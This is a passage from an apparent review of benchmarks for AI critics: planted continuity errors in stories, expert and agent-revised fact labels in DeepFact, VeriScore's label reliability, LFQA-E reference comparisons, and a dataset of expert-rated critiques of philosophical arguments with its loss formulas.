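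Nine undergraduate English majors took the test on 50 of the stories, with three students reading each story. The table compares them with some of the models. The false-alarm rates and the students' rate of locating errors are calculated from the other published figures.

| Critic | Altered stories called flawed | Error located | Unaltered stories called flawed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
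| English students | 64% | about 48% | about 12% | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 64% | about 31% | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 87% | 72% | about 41% | 0.66 |
| OpenAI's o1, low effort | 44% | 34% | about 3% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 45% | 33% | about 18% | 0.58 |

The first four have almost the same overall score but behave very differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet located more than twice as many errors as o1, but it also reported errors in about two in five of the unaltered stories, which o1 almost never did. Sclar and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched human performance. It found more of the errors than the students but also raised more false alarms. The human figures are uncertain by several points because they come from only 50 stories.

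The students' mistakes mostly came from overlooking details, while the models often misunderstood the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, called it a contradiction when a character said he wouldn't try on any suit more than once and then tried on several suits. Models also flagged magic in fairy tales and characters who were bluffing. Letting o1 and o3-mini reason for longer didn't improve their overall scores.

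Since GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten parts of the altered stories, a critic might detect its prose style instead of the contradiction. To test this, the team replaced the unaltered stories with complete GPT-4 Turbo rewrites, which should be consistent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as before, so they probably weren't relying on style. In another test, GPT-4o added an explanation to each altered story, meant to resolve the contradiction. Both models did much worse. They may have been reacting to any apparent contradiction, even one that the story explains, but nobody had checked that GPT-4o's explanations worked.

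Longer stories were much harder. On a second set of stories, averaging about 2,700 words, the best overall score was 0.53, compared with 0.51 for never reporting an error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still located 46 percent of the errors, but it also flagged about 70 percent of the unaltered stories as flawed. The labels for this set are also less certain, because the paper's lead author was the only person who checked two thirds of the stories. The models tested all date from early 2025 or before, so today's models may do much better on both sets.

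### Plot holes that nobody planted

Published stories can have plot holes of their own, so the unaltered stories are only assumed to be sound. To check this, the researchers had people review complaints that four models had made about unaltered stories. The reviewers upheld 8 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 37 complaints and 4 of o3-mini's 17, but only 2 of GPT-4o-mini's 54. The researchers removed the stories with upheld complaints before calculating the final scores, so the models were not penalized for those correct complaints. However, the models also got no credit for finding real plot holes, which are closer than planted ones to what an author would want a critic to find.

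Models also create plot holes when they write. Sclar and colleagues had several models summarize fairy tales in about 1,000 words, then used their best critic to look for continuity errors. It flagged errors in 31 percent of the originals and in at least 45 percent of each model's summaries. For the shorter stories, the rate rose from 14 percent in the originals to between 27 and 53 percent in modern retellings. The critic's false alarms could account for all of the 14 percent, and it may raise more of them on model-written text. But some of the errors are real. In one tale, a dragon sleeps for a year until his brothers wake him, then chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon chases the prince without waking up.

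Researchers have also planted flaws other than contradictions in stories. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), they altered 1,300 stories to introduce various writing problems. The models' feedback was specific and mostly accurate, but it often missed the biggest problem in the story. The models also had trouble deciding when to criticize a story and when to praise it. A grading method that counts complaints without weighing their importance would miss both weaknesses.

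## DeepFact and expert labels for long factual answers

Checking a long factual answer requires outside evidence, whereas a reader can check a plot hole against the rest of the story. The checker has to divide the answer into claims, find evidence for each one, and decide what to do when sources conflict or don't cover the point. This is true even of claims that may seem easy to look up, such as those about a drug trial or a soil bacterium.

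### Splitting, searching and deciding

Even dividing an answer into claims can give different results from one run to the next. VeriScore uses language models to extract the checkable claims from an answer and compare each with web search results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran it twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims less than half of the time.

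The choice of evidence also affects how many claims count as supported. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

Sources can also leave a claim unsettled. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) discusses the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, which is labeled true in an older benchmark. The study behind that label found no convincing link for the common variants of the gene. But a rare variant occurred in 0.7 percent of patients and 0.4 percent of the comparison group, and other researchers treat it as a risk factor. In another case, an AI-written report called reinforcement learning the "most promising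 approach" to a kind of scheduling problem. An expert found reviews that praised the method but none that showed it was better than other methods, so the claim was neither supported nor refuted.

*FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark that locates and explains each factual error. It contains 847 ChatGPT answers divided into about 4,400 segments, most of them single sentences. Trials with crowdworkers went badly, so the team used six expert annotators, including some of the researchers. Two annotators checked each answer. For every wrong segment, they recorded the type of error, what was wrong and the web pages they had relied on. They settled disagreements by discussing them with a reviewer.

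The two annotators gave the same label to about 91 percent of segments. But most segments were correct, so the annotators would often agree by chance. If each annotator marked segments wrong at the same rate as in the final labels, kappa is only about 0.54 for general knowledge and 0.51 for science. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) reports 75 percent agreement on whether a sentence contained an error and 60 percent on the exact type of error.

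GPT-4 found 24 percent of the wrong segments in FELM without help and 39 percent when given passages from the annotators' sources. A critic in real use would have to find those sources itself. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) points out that about two thirds of FELM's prompts are grade-school mathematics problems or requests for recommendations or writing, so FELM wasn't mainly a test of specialist knowledge.

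### Specialists and a hidden test

Huang and colleagues wanted labels for research reports, which are harder to label because they are long answers with citations that AI agents write after searching the web. They recruited PhD students who had published in relevant fields, such as public health and environmental engineering. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about checking, one from each of three AI systems. The test set has 15 reports, which at three per student implies only five experts.

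A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult one can take hours to check, so the team sampled about 40 per report. They favored claims that were central to the report's conclusions or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Of the sampled claims that nobody had altered, 27 percent were unsupported. The rate for whole reports is probably lower, because the sampling was designed to find errors.

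The experts labeled each sentence supported, inconclusive or contradictory, and a single faulty part counted against the whole sentence. For example, a report said that the 2024 PILLAR trial found that 75 percent of US participants preferred an injected HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The expert labeled this contradictory because the trial wasn't due to finish until December 2025 and the cited press release didn't mention it. The second reason is stronger because unfinished trials can publish interim results.

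Only one expert labeled each report, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. In a pilot study, second annotators from even a neighboring specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving the labels. The team instead tested the experts by hiding claims with known answers among the others. These made up 143 of the 621 claims in the test set. The researchers had made 120 of them false by altering a sentence. In one, for example, they changed the share of bacterial cells carrying an antibiotic resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. The other 23 were narrow claims that their cited source clearly supported.

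Working without AI help, the experts labeled 60.8 percent of the 143 known-answer claims correctly. Huang and colleagues conclude that expert labels are unreliable for this kind of work. The experts did miss many errors, catching between 53 and 73 percent of the 120 planted ones, depending on how they did on the 23 true claims. But the 60.8 percent figure is easy to misread, because calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84 percent. With so few true claims, the test also gives little evidence of how often experts reject sound ones.

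### Three rounds of revision

The team then let the experts revise their labels in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. An AI agent checks every claim and gives a verdict with its reasons.
2. Where the verdict differs from the current label, the expert compares the agent's reasons with the existing ones, and changes the label only if the agent's are stronger.
3. The team scores the agent against the revised labels.

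They did this three times, each time with a different agent. The first was SmolAgents, a general research agent running on GPT-4.1. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the team's own verifier, which searches for documents and then asks follow-up questions about each one.

| Round | Agent | Claims needing expert work | Known-answer claims labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 60.8% |
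| 1 | SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 247 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 182 | 90.9% |

The revisions took fairly little expert time. The benchmark required more than 400 hours of expert work, and about two thirds of the time experts spent on the test set went to the first, unaided round.

No comparison group reconsidered its labels without an agent, so part of the improvement may have come from the experts taking a second look. But the size of the first increase suggests that the agent helped a lot. Experts had mislabeled 40 of the known-answer claims that the agent got right, and they corrected 32 of them.

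### Whether the labels drift towards the agent

The obvious objection is that experts who read an AI's reasons may adopt its mistakes. Huang and colleagues published a breakdown of the known-answer claims by whether the expert and the agent were right. Its totals match the first round of revision, and its percentages convert to these counts:

| | Agent right (104 claims) | Agent wrong (39 claims) |
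|---|---|---|
| Expert right before revision | 64 | 23 |
| Expert right after revision | 96 | 19 |

The experts' accuracy rose from 62 to 92 percent on claims the agent judged correctly and fell from 59 to 49 percent on claims it judged incorrectly. In the second group, the experts changed 4 of their 23 correct labels to incorrect ones after the agent disagreed. The other 16 claims in that group, which both the experts and the agent had misjudged, all stayed mislabeled. This is unsurprising, because the procedure sends a claim back to the expert only when the agent disagrees with the label.

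The experts therefore made half as many mistakes after revision, but the share that the agent also made rose from 29 percent (16 of 56) to 71 percent (20 of 28).

The agent was right on 73 percent of these claims. If we count every verdict as either supported or unsupported, it agreed with 56 percent of the experts' original labels, which understates its accuracy by 17 points, and with 81 percent of their revised labels, which overstates it by 8. The revision made the benchmark more accurate but also biased it in favor of the agent that took part. This bias is worse than random label error, which lowers the scores of all good critics in much the same way.

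Using different agents in later rounds reduced the bias somewhat. After the third round, 13 known-answer claims still had the wrong label, so the experts must have corrected at least 7 of the 20 mistakes they had shared with the first agent. However, the second and third agents were the same program running on different models, so they probably miss some of the same errors.

Huang and colleagues took several other precautions:

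- They didn't tell the experts how good each agent was, and warned them that both the agents' verdicts and their own labels contained mistakes. This may have made the experts more skeptical, but the four lost labels occurred in spite of it.
- About a month later, the experts labeled the ordinary claims again, and 92.7 percent of their labels were the same. But they could see all the agents' verdicts and reasons while doing so. An expert whom an agent had misled could easily be misled again, so this is evidence that the labels are stable, not that they are independent of the agents.
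- The team plans a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than about 5 percent of the labels. They acknowledge that repeated updates can tune the benchmark to the agents' style of reasoning and search habits. The rule matters because they intend to have AI agents review most future disputes.

The known-answer claims are the best of these safeguards, but most of those claims are planted errors. An agent can show whether the resistance-gene figure is correct by quoting its original source. No such source exists for the claim that reinforcement learning is the most promising approach, so an expert's label there may depend more on how persuasive the agent is. Planted and real errors differed in Nikkei's news articles, which is a reason not to assume that experts resist bad arguments equally well on both.

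*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels shifted towards a model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task, but left open whether experts would be less susceptible. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own judgment. DeepFact's experts also recorded their own judgments first, in the unaided round, which makes it possible to measure the drift.

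The precautions are enough to show that revision improved the labels on planted errors, but not enough to show that it did so on the reports' own errors. A better test would give a sample of the revised claims to new specialists, who would see the sources the agents had found but not the agents' verdicts or reasons. In earlier work on fact-checking, Jain and colleagues found that showing people only the evidence did not lower their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

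### How the verifiers scored

The final test combined inconclusive and contradictory claims into one unsupported category. Huang and colleagues give precision and recall for supported claims. Because a critic is trying to find unsupported claims, the last two columns here convert those figures to approximate precision and recall for the unsupported category.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Unsupported claims found | Flagged claims that were unsupported |
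|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore (GPT-4.1) | 52.5% | 77% | 44% |
| SAFE (GPT-4.1) | 55.9% | 80% | 46% |
| GPT-Researcher (GPT-4.1) | 69.1% | 22% | 93% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 83.4% | 76% | 80% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 87.2% | 80% | 86% |

About 61 percent of the claims are supported, so a program that approved every claim would score higher than VeriScore and SAFE. Both read short extracts from search results and tend to call a claim unsupported when they find no evidence there, so they flag about two thirds of all claims. GPT-Researcher, an agent that reads more widely, flags only 9 percent because it accepts sources that are merely on the same topic.

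DeepFact-Eval does much better, but its scores should be discounted somewhat because the experts read both versions' reasons before settling the labels. Its lead over the older verifiers is probably real, since a version running on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.5 percent even though it was not used in the revisions, while SmolAgents was used and scored only 68.8 percent. The labels are still a weak basis for comparing DeepFact-Eval with a future verifier that is about as good. About half of the unsupported claims are planted errors, so its score on natural errors alone could be quite different.

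Some of DeepFact-Eval's misses were small. One report listed Natural Questions, a well-known question set, among sets that require combining several facts. DeepFact-Eval approved the sentence because the study in question did use all the sets listed. The expert marked it contradictory because questions in Natural Questions usually need only one fact. The score ignores severity, so this miss counts as much as missing an invented clinical result.

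The team also tested DeepFact-Eval on older benchmarks and reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the existing labels. On *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), which contains labeled claims from chatbot answers, it disagreed on 36 of 200 claims. The researchers attributed 32 of these disagreements to faulty or ambiguous labels and raised their estimate of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy from 82 to 93 percent. On a set of expert-written questions, specialists who didn't know either verdict agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28 of 30 disputed claims, although they were allowed to use language models. These reviews are good evidence that the old labels contain many mistakes. But reviewing only disagreements can never lower a verifier's score, because it leaves out the claims that the verifier and the label both got wrong.

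### When a true claim counts as a flaw

Many researchers label claims with a program such as VeriScore instead of using experts. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore's labels in a study of methods for training models to be more factual. Two of the researchers independently labeled 300 claims from the answers of six small models, including equal numbers that VeriScore had labeled supported and unsupported. They agreed on 78 percent of the claims they both labeled for web support, a kappa of 0.50.

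On the 203 claims where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65 percent of its "unsupported" ones. VeriScore is strict, since about a third of the claims it labels "unsupported" do have support in the search results.

This fault is tolerable when the labels are used to measure how factual a model's answers are, since it makes the model look somewhat worse than it is. It is much more serious when they are used to reward a critic for finding unsupported claims, because the reward then depends on the less reliable label.

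Suppose VeriScore labels 100 claims unsupported and 65 of them really are. Scored against VeriScore's labels, a critic that flags exactly those 65 has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 65 percent, so its F1 is 79 percent. A critic that flags all 100 gets a perfect score, even though 35 of its flags are wrong. Training a critic on this score would teach it to copy VeriScore's mistakes. It would probably learn to flag claims that are obscure or awkwardly worded, whether or not they are true.

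The 65 percent may understate the problem. The annotators used only the search results in front of them and counted "cannot tell" as unsupported, so rejecting a true claim counted as correct if the search had found no evidence for it. The figure also leaves out the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were presumably harder. However, it comes from about 80 rejected claims, and both annotators were authors of the study, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

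Labels for relevance had the same weakness. The annotators agreed with 99 percent of a language model's "relevant" labels, but with only 55 percent of its "irrelevant" labels. A critic rewarded for flagging the claims labeled irrelevant would be wrong nearly half of the time.

One remedy is to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that lack enough evidence. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, labels the two differently, and under its instructions, failing to obtain a source doesn't count as a contradiction. DeepFact's experts made a similar distinction, but the scoring removed it. Keeping it would let a benchmark give full credit for calling a claim false only when someone has found evidence against it.

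### Comparing answers with an expert-checked reference

Giving annotators a reference answer also spares them from verifying every claim independently. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) provides references for 1,618 questions from Chinese examinations and a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two annotators checked whether each reference covered the key points, and the team discarded it if either found it inadequate. Two annotators then read pairs of answers and chose the one that better covered the reference, or declared a tie.

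The annotators' kappa was about 0.65, even though they had the reference answer and had to reach 90 percent consistency on a trial set before starting. Three other people with doctorates matched the final labels 79.9 percent of the time on average. A reference answer helps, but people still have to judge which points matter and whether a differently worded answer makes them.

Labeling answers by their similarity to a reference can also exclude a reasonable answer. One question asked why drinking water doesn't make the pain of a kidney stone worse. According to the reference, the extra urine helps push the stone out. One answer gave a muddled version of this explanation, while the other began "It does" and described the writer's own experience in hospital. The first answer gets the better label because it has more in common with the reference. This method can't reward the second answer for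 disputing the question's premise, even if the writer is right.

Models did much worse than people. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, matched 62.5 percent of the labels, and GPT-4o matched 57.5 percent. The models had particular trouble with ties. When the annotators had judged two answers equally good, the best model in the main comparison agreed in only 9.2 percent of the English cases and 14.6 percent of the Chinese ones, and in the rest it nearly always chose one answer as better.

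## Rated critiques of philosophical arguments

No source can settle philosophical questions such as whether people have free will or which moral theory is best. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) therefore collected arguments and critiques of them, and rated by hand how good each critique was instead of labeling conclusions as right or wrong. A model taking the test rates the same critiques and does well if its ratings are close to the experts'.

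The benchmark therefore tests how well a model judges critiques rather than writes them. It is closest to the part of CriticEval in which models scored critiques written by other models.

### Agreeing about an argument but not its conclusion

Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if nobody can realistically find out the true answer, no accepted method would settle it, and people can still make progress by arguing about it. They claim that people can agree on the quality of an argument about such a question more easily than on the answer. They expect agreement to be easiest when the argument is a reply to a stated position, and sometimes when people judge one aspect of it at a time.

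Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, which judges an act by how much good it does overall. Bob could object that in some cases, such as the trolley problem, people's moral judgments seem to depend on more than the consequences. He could also object that the theory has trouble with infinite amounts of good. Even if they disagree about utilitarianism, Alice and Bob could agree that the trolley objection is more central to the theory, while the one about infinity is harder to dispute. They could also agree that the infinity objection would hardly matter if Alice had limited her proposal to finite cases.

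As evidence, Cooper and colleagues point out that few big philosophical debates have been settled, yet both sides often accept that the same arguments are important, and these arguments appear in textbooks. This shows that philosophers can agree on which arguments deserve an answer, but not that they agree on how much an argument weakens the position it attacks, which is what the benchmark's raters have to judge.

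### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

The 2025 version has 951 critiques of 442 positions. A position is a claim or argument about a topic such as decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind, politics or AI safety. The team adapted 168 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Most of the others came from students' coursework, language models and the team's own writing.

Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. The team generated many critiques, had its best judge models rate them, and then hand-picked from those the judges disagreed on and those they rated highly, rightly or wrongly. Experts took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate each critique of a short position.

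One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to the position, both premises are factual, because one reports what somebody believes and the other reports that her beliefs are true.

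According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because a person could accept that Aunt Dahlia has the belief described in that premise while denying that anybody ought to do anything. Another critique is aimed at the second premise, which implies a moral claim. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

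Three experts rated both critiques on seven scales from 0 to 1. These are the ratings of Emery Cooper, the main rater:

| Scale | What it measures | Critique of first premise | Critique of second premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 | 1 |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true | 0 | 1 |
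| Clarity | How well a careful reader can tell what it is arguing | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 | 1 |

The other two experts rated the first critique 0 and 0.05 overall, and the second 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the first critique 0.9. Its stated reason was that although the premise only describes a belief, the belief's content still implicitly introduces an "ought".

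Raters have written instructions for some questions on which they would otherwise disagree. An appeal to authority, such as the fact that most philosophers reject a view, adds nothing to a critique's strength, and neither does a bare complaint that a position is asserted without justification. Raters also have to take positions fairly literally. If the position is only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, the objection that the first system elects more extreme candidates has a centrality of 0, because the position doesn't include the claim that the system is better overall.

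### Why centrality and strength are multiplied

Centrality times strength is meant to give the proportion of the position that a critique refutes. Suppose the position is that X and Y are independent and each 50 percent likely, that either would imply Z, and that Z is therefore 75 percent likely. Refuting X alone lowers the probability of Z to 50 percent, a reduction of one third. A critique that attacks only X and refutes it has a centrality of 1/3 and a strength of 1. A critique that attacks both X and Y but refutes only X has a centrality of 1 and a strength of 1/3. The product is 1/3 in both cases, which matches the reduction in Z's probability.

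It is often unclear how to divide a real critique's credit between the centrality and strength scales. Suppose a critique says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails an extremely important criterion. Approval voting does fail the criterion, but the criterion isn't important. The attack is central but weak if its target is the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion, and strong but not central if its target is only the claim that approval voting meets this particular criterion.

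The ratings of an actual critique of approval voting show the same pattern. The objection is that voters still have to think strategically, because someone who likes two candidates may do better to vote for only one. One expert gave the critique a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, so the experts agreed closely on how much the critique damaged the position. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product to compare raters and score models.

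### The two scoring formulas

Both formulas measure error, or loss, so lower scores are better. The first considers only the order in which a model ranks critiques of the same position. Let r_i and r_j be an expert's overall ratings of two critiques, with r_i higher than r_j, and let r̂_i and r̂_j be the model's ratings. The ranking loss for the pair is

$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{r}_i > \hat{r}_j \\ \tfrac{1}{2}(r_i - r_j) & \text{if } \hat{r}_i = \hat{r}_j \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if } \hat{r}_i < \hat{r}_j \end{cases}$$

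If the expert rated two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a model that reverses their order gets a loss of 0.02, and one that rates them equally gets a loss of 0.01. Reversing the two Aunt Dahlia critiques would give the full loss of 1.0. Weighting the loss by the gap between ratings makes sense because a gap of 0.02 may be noise in the expert's ratings. The team averages the loss over all pairs for a position and then over all positions.

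This formula ignores how high the ratings are. If Claude Opus 4 had given the good Aunt Dahlia critique 0.95, its ranking loss for the pair would have been zero, even though it gave the worthless critique 0.9. The second formula, which the paper calls the custom weighted loss, catches such errors by comparing the ratings themselves:

$$L = 0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.2\,|\Delta_{\text{centrality} \times \text{strength}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|$$

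Each Δ is the difference between the expert's rating and the model's. If the expert rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, the other detailed ratings are unreliable, so the formula reduces to

$$L = 0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}|$$

Claude Opus 4 rated the critique of the first premise 0.9 overall, 1 for centrality, 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, and it matched Cooper on the other scales. Its loss against her ratings is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.73.

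Cooper and colleagues decided against the more familiar mean squared error because it rewards hedging. Suppose every critique deserves a rating of either 0 or 1, and a model identifies the correct rating for 80 percent of them. Its mean squared error is 0.20 if it answers 0 or 1, but 0.16 if it answers 0.2 or 0.8, even though it is no better at telling the two kinds of critique apart. On the real data, only a few of the best models had a lower mean squared error than a program that gives every critique the average rating.

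The weighted loss has a similar weakness. These are some of the 2025 results, measured against Cooper's ratings:

| Judge | Ranking loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| o3 | 0.094 | 0.236 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 | 0.358 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | not reported |

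Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ordered critiques no better than chance, but its weighted loss was lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. This is probably because the average overall rating is only a little above 0.3, so a model that usually gives high ratings has a large weighted loss even if it ranks better critiques above worse ones. The ranking loss measures judgment better, although it relies on less data. Only 279 of the positions have more than one rated critique, and many of those have only bad ones.

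Random ratings lose half of each gap on average, so a model that ranked every pair in the wrong order would lose about 0.35. GPT-5 lost about 23 percent of that maximum, compared with 50 percent for random ratings. Newer and larger models generally did better.

### How far the experts agreed

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. To check her ratings, three colleagues each rated more than 100 of the same critiques, and the team calculated their weighted loss against her first ratings as if they were models. (Cohen's kappa in its basic form is for labels, not ratings on a continuous scale.)

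| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three colleagues agreed with Cooper more closely than GPT-5 did, though not perfectly. GPT-5's loss was about one and a half times Oesterheld's.

The team also studied 52 critiques of 19 positions more closely. Four experts rated all 52, and two others rated 43 and 23 of them. The experts worked independently at first, then discussed their differences in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the critique itself, not merely because others disagreed.

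The experts' average weighted losses against the group's final average rating ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. This comparison favors the experts, because each of them contributed to the average and GPT-5 did not. GPT-5's loss was higher, at 0.206, against Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques, so some of that error probably came from noise in one person's ratings. However, the margins of error are wide enough that the difference between GPT-5's two losses could be chance.

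Cooper removed much of the noise in her ratings by going over them again, without any discussion, which cut her loss from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best judge models' ratings while doing so, but felt that the second look helped much more than the models did. This makes it more likely that a second look explains some of the improvement in DeepFact's labels.

### The three disagreements that remained

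Most of the large disagreements shrank to a difference of at most 0.3 between any two raters. Many arose because raters had read a text differently, overlooked something, or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Disagreements about correctness often came from bad estimates of how much of a critique was true, which were easy to fix.

Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters interpreted a text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.

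Another concerned how convincing a thought experiment was. The position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom, because a person is unfree only if somebody else interferes. The critique compares a person born without legs to one whose legs the government removed at birth. Both live with the same limitation, so it seems odd to say that only one of them is free to walk. The experts' ratings of the critique's strength range from 0.30 to 0.83. A defender of the position would say that the government's interference makes the difference, and a rater who shares that intuition will find the critique weak.

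The last was about whether the position already accounted for the critique. The position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households and compensating them. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it overrides people's choices, so the critique may add nothing new. But the position includes no argument for why equality should matter more than that right. The experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

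Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments instead of conclusions reduces subjectivity substantially but can't eliminate it. The most direct evidence is a critique whose strength the raters largely agreed on despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. This is what the thesis predicts, but it is only one case. The paper doesn't report how much the raters disagreed about the conclusions of all the positions. If they mostly agreed about those too, their agreement about arguments would be much weaker evidence for the thesis.

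The thesis also works less well for some critiques than for others. If a position depends on the existence of God and a critique denies that God exists, a rater can't judge the critique's strength without taking a side on whether God exists. Background knowledge causes a similar problem. One position is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find this view intuitive, but philosophers know strong arguments against it. The raters didn't always agree on how much those arguments should count against a critique that doesn't mention them.

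Cooper and colleagues found that differences of interpretation caused much more disagreement than differences of opinion about the conclusion. They think this supports their view that arguments need context, since a longer position would make it clearer what its author already knows. It also means a model can lose points for a reasonable reading of a short text if Cooper read it differently.

### Extended reasoning made little difference

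Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models with and without extended reasoning before answering, to test whether it improves their ratings. The ranking loss was lower with reasoning in six pairs, higher in three and the same in one. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. No difference was larger than 0.015, which is within the margins of error.

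Their best guess at an explanation is that companies train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. They didn't test this, for example by training a model to reason about arguments and measuring the change.

The prompt's instruction to think step by step may also explain part of the result, because it led even the models without extended reasoning to write some reasoning before giving a rating. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later post about the same dataset, compared step-by-step reasoning with immediate ratings. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking loss of 0.050 with reasoning and 0.065 without it, while the smaller Qwen 3.6-27B had losses of 0.100 and 0.108. Some reasoning seems to help, at least for the stronger model. The 2025 experiment shows only that more reasoning made no consistent difference to the models of that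 time.

### One main rater and some telltale styles

The clearest limitation is that a model's score mostly measures its agreement with one person, Cooper. Averaging many people's ratings would remove random errors, but most critiques in the dataset have only one. If Cooper consistently undervalues some kind of argument, a model that values it correctly will lose points every time.

Extra raters from the same circle wouldn't necessarily reveal such a bias. Four of the six raters wrote the paper, and the other two are thanked in it. One of the positions is a blog post by Oesterheld, and the team debated its intended conclusion. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. Ratings from philosophers outside the group, including some with opposing views, would test the thesis much more strongly.

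A critique's style is also a clue to its quality. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the team's own long critiques are almost always strong. A model could therefore score well by recognizing who wrote a critique, without following its argument. Except in some early ratings, the team hid the sources from the raters, but the raters could often tell when a language model had written the text, which may have affected their ratings.

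*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gives some evidence about how models respond to style. In one test, Qwen 3.6-27B rated 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. It gave 0.9 or higher to 29 percent of the model-written critiques but to only 10 percent of the human-written ones. So the style of the weak critiques, if it had any effect, probably lowered Qwen's own score as a judge. However, the team had chosen some of the model-written critiques because other judge models overrated them, which may explain part of the difference.

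The shortcut is a bigger concern once a model has trained on the dataset, because the model can learn that critiques in a certain style tend to get low ratings. After training on about 340 rated critiques, Qwen no longer rated any of the 100 bad critiques 0.9 or higher. Its improvement persisted when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so it wasn't just recognizing particular phrases. It could still have relied on features that survive rewording, such as how detailed a critique is.

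Training for longer on very little data more than halved the model's ranking loss on one set of unseen critiques, from 0.111 to 0.053. But the same expert rated both the training critiques and the unseen ones, so the model may have learned that expert's preferences as well as how to judge arguments. Checking this would require new raters.

### The released versions and newer models

The dataset has never been fully public. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* offered about 500 of more than 1,000 rated critiques to researchers whom the team knew or could easily vet. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that by August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. It is now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), and researchers still have to request access.

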